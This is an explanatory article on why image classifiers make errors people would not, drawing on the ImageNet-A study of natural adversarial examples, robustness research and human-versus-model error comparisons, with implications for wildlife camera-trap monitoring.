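# Why image-recognition systems make mistakes no person would make, and what this means for environmental monitoring

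## How an image classifier reaches a label, and where the two examples come from

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, with a score for each label. Ecologists use classifiers to sort photographs from camera traps, which are unattended cameras that photograph whatever triggers their sensor. Similar programs sort pictures of trapped insects or satellite images of farmland. A good classifier is right most of the time on ordinary test photographs. But it sometimes makes mistakes no person would make, labeling a clear photograph of an object in plain view as something else entirely.

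Both examples come from the same research paper. The first is a real error, in which a widely used network labelled a photograph of a dragonfly "manhole cover" with 99% confidence. The second, in which a classifier mistakes a Persian cat for a candle, is a hypothetical case that the researchers used to explain how they had chosen their test material.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Classifiers commonly shrink or crop the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 150,528 numbers. The classifier then calculates a label from these numbers using only arithmetic.

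The classifier does its arithmetic in layers. In a convolutional network, the design that dominated image recognition through the 2010s, the layers consist largely of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, such as three by three, that the program slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. One filter may give large sums along vertical edges, another on patches of orange. The next layer applies its own filters to those sums instead of to the pixels, so it can detect combinations of edges and colours. After dozens of layers, the numbers represent patterns as complex as fur or wheels. The network in the dragonfly example, ResNet-50, is a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its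 result to its input instead of replacing the input, which makes such a deep network easier to train.

A vision transformer, a design that came into wide use after 2020, cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, and every layer updates each list with a weighted mixture of the lists from all the patches. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer. A convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts, because a three-by-three filter covers only neighbouring pixels.

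Both designs finish in the same way. The last layer produces one score for each label, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of label $i$, $p_i$ is its share, and the sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose the list has only three labels and the scores are 5 for "dragonfly", 3 for "banana" and 1 for "candle". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the shares are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The program reports the label with the largest share, "dragonfly", and that share is its confidence.

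The shares add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so this three-label program would still label a photograph of a teapot as a dragonfly, a banana or a candle. The formula also doesn't guarantee that answers given at 87% confidence are right 87% of the time. That has to be tested by experiment, and for many networks it is false.

### Training and the ImageNet labels

Engineers train the filters on photographs with known labels instead of writing the filters by hand. The weights start out random, so the network's first labels are no better than guesses. For each small batch of photographs, the engineers compute the share that the network gives to the correct label, work out whether raising or lowering each weight would increase that share, and adjust every weight slightly in that direction. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and training goes through the whole collection of photographs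 many times.

This procedure strengthens whatever raises the share of the correct label. The label applies to the whole photograph, so the network gets no information about which pixels show the dragonfly and which show the reed it sits on.

Image classifiers are usually trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The standard training and test set is its 1,000-class version, ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. Researchers test a network on pictures kept out of training, because it can do well on familiar ones by memorising them. An annual contest made ImageNet famous. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a convolutional network called AlexNet won the contest by a large margin in 2012, and convolutional networks took over the field.

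The 1,000 labels are an odd mix, and not all of them are suitable for a test. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the source of both the dragonfly and the cat, leaves out "iPod" because iPods had changed so much since 2012, "spiral" because it is too coarse, and "valley" because valleys are so often the background to something else. It keeps "bee" but drops "bee house", "bee eater" and "honeycomb", because the four tend to overlap. The label for dragonflies also includes the names "darning needle", "snake doctor" and "mosquito hawk". Many things have no label, including verdigris, the green crust on old copper. When the researchers ran ResNet-50 on a picture of verdigris, the output was "jigsaw puzzle" at 99%.

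Image classifiers gave strange labels before AlexNet. An entry from the University of Tokyo to the 2010 contest, which used an earlier list of labels, ranked its five best guesses for each picture. For an analog clock, they were wolf spider, tarantula, scorpion, black widow and hognose snake. The clock may resemble a spider in having thin dark lines that run out from a centre, but no person would confuse the two. For a fur coat, the first guess was a Scottish deerhound and the second was a fur coat. This counts as correct under top-5 accuracy, a common measure in the contest's early years, because the right label is among the five guesses. It counts as an error under top-1 accuracy, which considers only the first guess. From here on, "accuracy" without a qualifier means top-1 accuracy.

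### Accuracy, precision, recall and distribution shift

Accuracy is the share of all images that a classifier labels correctly. It is a poor measure of performance when the thing of interest is rare, as it usually is in wildlife monitoring.

In an invented example, a camera trap in a forest takes 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a lynx. A classifier with two labels, "lynx" and "other", labels 60 photographs "lynx", and 40 of those labels are correct. It misses 10 photographs of lynxes and wrongly labels 20 others "lynx", so 970 of its 1,000 labels are correct and its accuracy is 97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that returned "other" every time would reach 95%.

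Two further measures apply only to the lynx. Precision is the share of "lynx" reports that are right, here 40 of 60, or 67%. When precision is low, the records include many lynx that were never there. Recall is the share of lynx photographs that the classifier labels "lynx", here 40 of 50, or 80%. When it is low, many lynx that were photographed are missing from the records.

Now suppose the same classifier labels 1,000 photographs from a snowy valley, 50 of which again show a lynx. It labels 50 photographs "lynx", and 20 of those labels are correct.

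| | Forest | Snowy valley |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that show a lynx | 50 | 50 |
| "Lynx" reports | 60 | 50 |
| Correct "lynx" reports | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |
| Precision | 67% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |

Accuracy has fallen by three points, while recall has halved. The total number of reports is still correct, but only because the 30 false reports happen to offset the 30 missed animals.

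The classifier is the same in both places, but the pictures have changed. A difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. Snow, fog or a branch across the lens can cause it, and so can the habits of photographers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work by Recht and others, who found that ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups. A camera trap may instead capture only the back half of a deer at night.

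Shift can also come from the labels, when a photograph shows something that is not on the classifier's list, like the verdigris. Hendrycks and colleagues built one test set, ImageNet-O, from pictures of such things, and another, ImageNet-A, from hard photographs of things that do have a label.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference between collections of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the numbers a network produces for each collection and is zero when those statistics match. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. A distance of 50 indicates a large difference, but it doesn't by itself show how the images differ or how many a classifier will mislabel.

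### The dragonfly happened and the cat did not

Hendrycks and his co-authors, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, released their paper in 2019 and published a revised version in 2021 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. The paper is about what they called natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs that are clear to people but that a classifier gets wrong. They found these by downloading pictures in bulk and discarding every one that ResNet-50 got right. The 7,500 pictures they finally kept make up ImageNet-A, which they meant only as a test. Training on it would be "just memorizing these examples", Hendrycks told MIT's Technology Review, in an interview that TNW (2019) quoted.

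The dragonfly appears in the opening figure of the published version. Next to the unaltered photograph, Hendrycks and colleagues print the true class and, in red, the label and confidence that ResNet-50 returned, "Manhole Cover (99%)". The same figure shows a fox squirrel classified as a sea lion, also at 99%, and elsewhere in the paper other dragonflies are classified as a sea lion and a banana.

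The 99% should be interpreted with some caution. The two ResNet-50 networks that did the filtering chose among 200 labels, not the full 1,000, and for one of them the researchers ignored the other 800 scores. Leaving terms out of the sum at the bottom of the softmax formula can only raise the remaining shares. The caption doesn't specify which list the 99% refers to. If it was the short one, the share on the full list would have been lower, perhaps by very little, and a label outside the 200 might even have come first. The classifier still made a mistake in either case, because "dragonfly" was among the 200 labels and scored lower than "manhole cover".

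The cat example, by contrast, comes from a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues justify their choice of 200 classes. They wanted any confusion between these classes to be egregious. ImageNet-1K has separate labels for Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers, two breeds that most people could not tell apart, so mixing them up is not a very remarkable mistake. They wrote that confusing the terriers does less to expose a classifier's faults than "mistaking a Persian cat for a candle". They do not report the cat error as a result or give a confidence score for it.

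A network could in principle mistake a Persian cat for a candle, or the reverse, because both are among the 200 classes. The researchers report a more understandable error, in which networks confused Persian cats with lynxes. This happened so often that the team capped the number of images for any one confusion at 15, to stop a few common mistakes from filling the collection. They also report that a classifier labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin and no carved face. That error and the dragonfly error are better examples for anyone who wants a documented case.

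This distinction is easy to lose in retelling, especially because a story about another mislabelled cat is also circulating. In 2017 a student group at MIT got a network to label a picture of a cat as guacamole. Smithsonian Magazine explains that the students had first added faint pixel noise that people can't see. The picture is therefore an adversarial example, an image deliberately altered to make a classifier err, so it isn't evidence of how classifiers handle ordinary photographs.

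Press accounts misreported other parts of the paper. Futurism told readers that machine vision systems have no idea what they are looking at "about two percent of the time", but 2% is roughly the accuracy of several standard networks on ImageNet-A, so they failed on about 98% of those photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, such networks are usually right more than 90% of the time. Neither number is a failure rate for machine vision in general. New's *Testing How Well AI Deals with Adversarial Examples* described the 7,500 images as "designed to fool" classifiers, but the researchers selected existing photographs from sites such as iNaturalist, where people post pictures of animals they have seen.

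For dragonflies alone, the team started with 81,413 photographs and selected 80. A picture found this way shows that the error can occur, but not how common such errors are among unselected pictures. The output "manhole cover" also doesn't reveal its cause, which might be the texture of the wings, a colour, the ground behind the insect, or the lack of an option to return no label. ResNet-50 is also more than ten years old, which raises the question of whether newer models, trained on far more data, still make mistakes like this.

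These mistakes also matter for wildlife monitoring. A contributor to WILDLABS, an online community for conservation technology, describes a model that kept labeling streaks of spider web as people. He guesses that it had learned to treat any upright shape with a lump on top and something sticking out at an angle as a person. Better models made this mistake less often, but he still saw many cases of a good model making this kind of error with very high confidence. Anyone looking at one of these pictures would correct the label in a second, but he was processing millions of pictures, and at that scale most labels go into the records without anyone checking them. This raises the question of how far the wrong labels shift estimates of which species live where.

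## Natural adversarial examples and how they were collected

Researchers call the dragonfly photograph a natural adversarial example, although the person who took it and posted it online was not trying to fool a classifier. In the older usage, an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to make a model fail. Hendrycks and colleagues, who quote that definition, widened the term to include ordinary, unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong, because an adversary can find them by searching a large collection.

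A natural adversarial example is a photograph that a classifier mislabels even though a person can see what the object is. Nobody has altered the photograph to cause the error, and it shows an object from exactly one of the classes on the classifier's list. Because the definition depends on the classifier making an error, a picture can be a natural adversarial example for one network and easy for another.

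### Altered pictures and unknown objects

A crafted adversarial example usually starts as a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. A program calculates which small changes to the pixels would most reduce the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, then makes them. Engineers use the same calculation to train the classifier, but in training it adjusts the weights instead of the pixels. The MIT students' picture of a cat, which a network labelled guacamole, is an example.

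A corrupted image also differs from the original photograph, but nobody tailored the damage to a particular model. Corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression. Even very slight damage can change a model's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows a noisy picture that a network labelled "space shuttle" with 99% confidence. After ordinary JPEG compression, which a person can hardly notice, the same network labelled it "submarine" with 52% confidence.

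When an image belongs to an unknown class, such as the verdigris in ImageNet-O, none of the classifier's labels is correct. The best it can do is give them all low confidence.

| Kind of image | Change to the pixels | Correct label on the list? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial example | None | Yes | Dragonfly labelled "manhole cover" |
| Crafted adversarial example | Chosen to make a model fail | Yes | Cat labelled "guacamole" |
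| Corrupted image | Made without regard to any model | Yes | Noisy, compressed space shuttle labelled "submarine" |
| Image of an unknown class | None | No | Verdigris labelled "jigsaw puzzle" |

### Are crafted examples and errors under noise the same thing?

Many researchers had found crafted adversarial examples mysterious because such tiny changes to a picture were enough to produce them. Ford and his co-authors argued that the changes are about as small as one should expect for a classifier that sometimes fails on noisy pictures.

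The argument is geometrical. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The points that the classifier gets wrong lie in some region of that space. For simplicity, we can assume that the boundary of this region is flat.

Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. The picture moves a total distance of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. But this movement is spread over 3,072 directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Along that one direction, the picture typically moves by only about 0.1. If 1% of the noisy copies still end up on the wrong side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds that value 1% of the time. The general formula is

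$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $d$ is the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. Here $d$ is about 0.23. An attacker who puts the whole change into the one useful direction has to move the picture by 0.23, while noise that moves it by 5.54 causes an error only one time in a hundred. That makes the crafted error about 24 times closer. The ratio grows with the size of the picture. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same noise covers a distance of about 38.8 and $d$ doesn't change, so the crafted error is about 167 times closer.

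The boundaries in real networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula by experiment. For each test picture, they measured how much noise it took to produce 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error they could find. For most pictures, its distance was close to the prediction. For example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024, so the flat boundary is only an approximation. Ford and colleagues also used a theorem about the normal distribution to show that, for pictures that already contain noise, a flat boundary is the best case. Whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of the noisy copies lie within distance $d$ of an error.

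The link between noise and crafted examples is well supported, but the link is less consistent for other corruptions. Adversarial training, which means training on crafted examples, made networks better on noisy and blurred pictures but worse in fog and at low contrast. On one set of small pictures, accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast was 55% with this training and about 85% without it.

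The argument doesn't apply to the dragonfly. Ford and colleagues considered only altered copies of training or test pictures, and assumed that each copy keeps the label of its original. A new photograph of a dragonfly on a reed isn't a noisy copy of any other photograph, so the formula has no starting point for measuring distance. Their appendix offers very weak evidence of a connection, since it comes from only one two-dimensional slice through the space of pictures. In that slice, an ordinary test error and a crafted error, both labelled "elephant", fall in the same connected region.

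A larger study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the connection is weak. The researchers ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether models that resist altered pictures also do better on new, unaltered photographs than their ordinary accuracy would predict. The new photographs came from ImageNetV2, a second test set that three of the researchers had helped make by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation was 0.24 for pictures altered by corruptions and −0.05 for those altered by crafted attacks, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

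The one exception they found was that adversarially trained models changed their labels less between neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, although they usually weren't more accurate overall. This fits the geometry, since neighbouring frames are slightly altered copies of each other. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs don't come in such near-identical pairs, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network scored 1.68%, slightly below the 2.17% of an ordinary one.

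### How the 7,500 photographs were selected

Adversarial filtration means building a test set by discarding every image that a chosen model gets right. Researchers had already used it for language tests, usually to remove only the easiest questions. Hendrycks and colleagues, who believed they were the first to collect an image set this way, kept only the hardest pictures and ignored those of medium difficulty.

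The team began with pictures that already had rough labels. They took animal photographs from iNaturalist, which has millions named by users, and photographs of objects from Flickr, which has even more, tagged by users. They added results from the search engine DuckDuckGo. They didn't rely on ImageNet's own test photographs because there were too few, and for some of the 200 classes none would have passed the first round of filtering.

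The team filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks that chose among the 200 classes only, one of which had been trained further on those classes. Each network labelled ten crops of every photograph, normally the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. If any of the twenty labels was correct, the team deleted the photograph.

The team also deleted a photograph if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This removed the near misses, in which "dragonfly" had come a close second, and left only photographs on which the networks had failed badly.

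The next step limited any one confusion to 15 photographs. Finally, graduate students picked photographs from the shortlist by hand. They had memorised the classes so that they would notice when a picture contained a second object from one of them. A photograph of a dragonfly on a mushroom would be unsuitable, since "mushroom" is one of the 200 classes and would be a fair answer. The students also checked that each picture was clear and showed what the user had said it did. Building ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O took them several months.

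The counts for dragonflies show how much each stage removed.

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap on confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| After selection by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

If no wrong label could appear more than 15 times, the 1,452 photographs in the third row must have had at least 97 different wrong labels, out of only 199 possible. So the manhole cover was one of many things ResNet-50 could mistake a dragonfly for, and the errors can't all come from a few lookalikes.

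The last row depends on how much time the students had as well as on the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they could have selected hundreds more dragonflies with more time. Even so, 80 is more than twice the average of 37.5 photographs per class (7,500 photographs in 200 classes).

### Why networks that had no part in the filtering also failed

The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A were certain to do badly on it. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-50 scored 0.00% on the set, which confirms only that the filter worked.

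The informative results come from other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained another ResNet-50, with the same design but different random starting weights, and its accuracy was 2.17%. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with a different pattern of connections between its layers, scored 2.16%. Such networks usually reach at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and random guessing among 200 labels would give 0.5%.

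DenseNet-121 labelled only about 160 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A correctly, even though they were chosen using only ResNet-50's mistakes. Researchers call this overlap in mistakes transfer. If the two networks made their mistakes on different photographs, DenseNet-121 might have done as well as it does on ordinary photographs, which would mean labelling about 6,750 correctly. The fair comparison might be lower than that, because photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist may be harder in general.

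The ImageNet-A photographs fooled, to some degree, every design that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, including older and weaker networks such as AlexNet, which classified only 1.77% of them correctly. A small vision transformer did better, at about 19%. Nobody could have been sure in advance that the photographs would fool such different models. In language tests, questions that one model got wrong had not reliably been hard for weaker models, and most crafted adversarial examples had transferred only between models of the same family.

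*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021), a study of ordinary ImageNet pictures, helps to explain this. It compared 13 networks, most of them versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The study varied the networks' design, training procedure, order of training pictures and random starting weights. On average, the networks were about 69% accurate. If their errors had been independent and all pictures equally hard, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the 50,000 pictures, and there would probably have been no picture that all 13 got wrong. In fact, all 13 were right on 48.2% of the pictures and wrong on 14.3%, which is more than 7,000 pictures.

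The pattern also held for 11 models that Meding and colleagues chose to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer and a model trained on images together with text. At least 10 of the 11 models classified 46.0% of the pictures correctly (the "trivial" pictures), and at least 10 got another 11.5% wrong (the "impossible" ones). Wrong labels in ImageNet explain only a small part of this pattern. When the researchers compared the models on only the remaining pictures, much of the agreement disappeared, and for many pairs of models the overlap in errors was close to what chance would produce. Different networks therefore do learn different things, but the differences show mainly on pictures outside the trivial and impossible groups.

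The filter probably concentrated the same kind of shared difficulty in ImageNet-A. This limits how well people can catch errors by running a second classifier and looking for disagreements, because the second classifier will also be wrong on many of the worst pictures.

### Does a set chosen for failure exaggerate?

The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs because at least one of the ResNet-50s had recognised the dragonfly in at least one crop, or had come reasonably close. The 2% accuracy applies only to the photographs that remained. The dragonfly counts therefore don't really support the opening claim of Gizmodo's report on ImageNet-A, that it is "still remarkably easy to fool the machines".

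The 11% that passed the filter isn't an error rate for dragonflies either. A photograph had to fail in all ten crops to pass, so a ResNet-50 that processed only the central crop would have disagreed with the users' labels at least 11% of the time, and probably more often. But some of the 8,925 photographs must have shown a tiny speck over a pond, two insects, or something that wasn't a dragonfly, and nobody checked how many. The 80 that the students kept imply at least about one clear failure per thousand photographs. The true rate is higher, because the cap removed 7,473 photographs without regard to quality and the students stopped long before they ran out of good ones, but the published counts don't allow a better estimate.

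The set is also unfair to ResNet-50 in particular. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran several networks on both ordinary ImageNet pictures and ImageNet-A.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 1.75% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45% | 1.37% |
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 2.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 0.21% |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 75.75% | 9.64% |

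ResNet-50 scores lowest, below random guessing and far below AlexNet, which is a much worse classifier by any ordinary measure. The vision transformer has exactly the same accuracy as ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures but gets about 46 times as many of the ImageNet-A photographs right. Some of that gap may reflect a real advantage of the transformer, and some of it exists because the team filtered the photographs with ResNet-50 rather than a transformer, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

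Taori and colleagues found the same effect across their collection of models. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary pictures, the curve bent sharply at ResNet-50's level of accuracy. Models below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above it, each extra percentage point on ordinary pictures came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Unfiltered test sets showed no such bend. Models lost less accuracy on them, and better models closed the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues concluded that filtering may produce a set that is hard only for the models of its time, and not necessarily a harder kind of picture. They point to Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model scored 86%.

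The most thorough test of the objection also comes from language. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeatedly filtered four existing test sets, using 18 different models as the filter. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was used. The model used as the filter lost more accuracy than the others, as ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-A. The order of the models also changed from filter to filter, so a ranking on any one filtered set depended partly on which model had filtered it.

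Phang and colleagues also found that filtering tends to collect questions whose answers people dispute. If annotators can't agree on an answer, models will often miss the official one, so the filter keeps the question. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which describes a filtering method for both language and images, likewise reports that people did somewhat worse on a filtered language test, though their scores fell much less than any model's. ImageNet-A is better protected against this problem than most filtered sets, because the students looked at every photograph they kept. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of the set correctly, so most of the labels are probably right.

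### What ImageNet-A can measure

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for filtering because ordinary test sets make classifiers look more accurate than they are. Many of ImageNet's test photographs are simple close-ups that also contain what the researchers call spurious cues. A cow usually stands in a green pasture, so a network can score well on cows by detecting grass. If the test photographs come from the same sources as the training photographs, both contain the grass and the network's accuracy looks excellent. Filtering removes the pictures that such a cue is enough to solve, so the remaining ones show how the network does without it. The 2% figure comes from these filtered pictures, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't present it as a rate for classifiers in general use.

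This is a good reason to build a hard test set, and the transfer between networks shows that the difficulty isn't peculiar to one model. But the score doesn't predict how many mistakes a classifier will make in use, because that also depends on how common such pictures are. Suppose a monitoring project receives 100,000 photographs of dragonflies and has two classifiers that are equally good on easy pictures but score 2% and 90% on pictures like those in ImageNet-A. If one photograph in a thousand is like that, the better classifier will label 88 more photographs correctly, which the project will hardly notice. If one in ten is, it will label 8,800 more correctly. ImageNet-A can show that the second classifier is better at these pictures, but the project needs an unselected sample of its own photographs to find out how common they are.

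The set also mixes several kinds of difficulty. Li and colleagues argue that many of its photographs are hard because the background is large, cluttered or unusual, while the object itself may be normal. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each photograph and cropped it to the centre, which raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 0.09% to 14.58% with no new training. The network could therefore already recognise the object in about one photograph in seven once the object filled more of the frame. A new model can gain a good deal on ImageNet-A just by using the middle of the picture, without getting any better at telling objects apart.

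## When a machine's mistake is one a person would not make

The statement that no person would label the dragonfly "manhole cover" combines three claims: people do better than the classifier on pictures like this one, the label is far from the truth, and people make their mistakes on other pictures. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A classifier may be as accurate as a person overall and still fail on pictures that everyone finds easy. It may also fail on exactly the pictures that people get wrong, but give labels that would never occur to them.

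Researchers therefore use two measures besides accuracy. Semantic distance is how far apart two labels are in meaning. Error consistency is how much two observers tend to fail on the same images, beyond what chance would produce.

### How accurate people are on ImageNet-A

The networks of 2019 had about 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated from their graduate students that people would have 90%. That estimate is probably too high for people in general, because graduate students had also built the set and thrown out pictures they found unclear. They knew the classes by heart too, while most people wouldn't know that "harvestman" was a possible answer, or what a harvestman is.

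*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports an outside check in which one annotator judged 200 ImageNet-A photographs without seeing any model's output. The annotator marked 60 as unclear, so many photographs in the set may not be obvious to everyone. Of the other 140, 10% had a wrong label. If that rate holds for the whole set, a person who made no mistakes would score only about 90%, and the missing 10% may have little to do with human error.

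Unclear and mislabelled photographs explain only part of the gap between people and machines. Even if people failed on every photograph that the annotator found unclear or mislabelled, they would still be right on about 126 of the 200, or 63%. That is about thirty times the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that was not used to filter the photographs.

### How far the wrong label is from the right one

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. One way to judge an error is to find the smallest branch that contains both the correct label and the predicted one. A Norwich terrier and a Norfolk terrier share a small branch within the canine branch. A Persian cat and a lynx share the feline branch, which has 13 classes. A fox squirrel and a sea lion share the mammal branch, which has 218. A Persian cat and a candle share no branch smaller than the whole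 tree, and the same is true of a dragonfly and a manhole cover.

A fine-grained error confuses classes within a small branch, while an egregious error confuses classes from different large branches, though there is no agreed boundary between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues picked the 200 classes of ImageNet-A to make confusions egregious, which partly explains its many absurd errors. A network that can choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels has far more chances to make a fine-grained error, because 130 of those labels are canines.

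In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined the wrong labels that networks give to images deliberately altered to fool them. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, altered them to fool one network, and kept the 289,244 altered copies that also fooled another. About 71% of these copies received a label that was already among the network's five best guesses for the unaltered photograph. Many also received a label from the same branch of ImageNet's category hierarchy as the correct one.

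| Branch | Classes in the branch | Errors that stayed in the branch | Expected if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Insect | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The last column is calculated from the number of labels. For a bird, 58 of the 999 wrong labels are other birds, so a random wrong label would be a bird 5.8% of the time. The real rate is about twelve times higher. Even deliberate attacks on a network therefore usually produce a neighbouring label, and only one error in ten gave a living thing a label outside the organism branch. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many reported successes of such attacks are plausible confusions, and that confusing two brown dogs shouldn't count the same as misreading a road sign. They used photographs that every network classified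 easily before the alteration, so the one in ten is not an estimate for natural errors.

Distance in the tree is also an imperfect guide to what people would confuse. Luccioni and Rolnick's *Bugs in the Data* reports that most of the wrong pictures in ImageNet's "centipede" class show millipedes or furry caterpillars. According to the paper, a centipede is about as closely related to either as a human is to a fish. People confuse these animals because they look alike, and a tree based on meaning or ancestry records only part of that resemblance. A coiled garden hose and a snake are far apart in the tree, but many people have mistaken a hose for a snake.

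### Whether people and classifiers fail on the same pictures

Error consistency ignores the wrong label altogether. It uses only whether each observer was right or wrong on each picture, and compares how often the two agree in this sense with how often they would agree by chance. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here $p_{obs}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{exp}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a person is right on 90% of the pictures and a model on 80%. By chance, both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, then

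$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.23$$

In a set of 100 pictures, this means the model makes 20 errors and the person makes 10, with five on the same pictures. Chance alone would give two shared errors. The person is right on the other 15 pictures that the model gets wrong.

A kappa of 0 means that the two observers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains the values in between with a model in which the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the pictures and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals that fraction.

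When two observers' accuracies differ, kappa can't reach 1. In the example above, the person and the model can agree on at most 90% of the pictures, which happens if all ten of the person's errors are among the model's twenty. Kappa is then 0.62. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. Kappa is therefore almost useless for the pictures that prompted the question. On ImageNet-A, with people at 90% and a network at 2%, it can't exceed about 0.005. Experimenters therefore use pictures that people sometimes get wrong, usually by distorting them or showing them very briefly.

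The most common test of this kind, model-vs-human, has 16 broad categories such as "bear" and "bottle". Its pictures include silhouettes, sketches and photographs with added noise, and people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest published kappa between a model and people on this test had been 0.31, for the image generator Imagen used as a classifier. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 reached 0.28. It is a vision-language model, which means it was trained on images together with text so that it can match a picture to any written label.

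Some researchers had credited Imagen's score to its ability to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the pictures for OpenCLIP in the same way, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Moderately blurring the pictures instead raised it to 0.37, which by their account closes half of the remaining gap to the agreement between one person and another. The blur roughly matches what the human eye and early visual system pass on in 200 milliseconds. Part of the apparent difference between people and models therefore arose because the models were using detail that the people had no time to see.

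As models have become more accurate, their errors have not become much more like people's. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 models and 19 people on photographs with six artificial distortions, chosen because they hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. People had 2.5 seconds per picture. The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. Yet kappa between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, the same range earlier research found for older models on other pictures. The researchers conclude that the newer models succeed by using different strategies from people.

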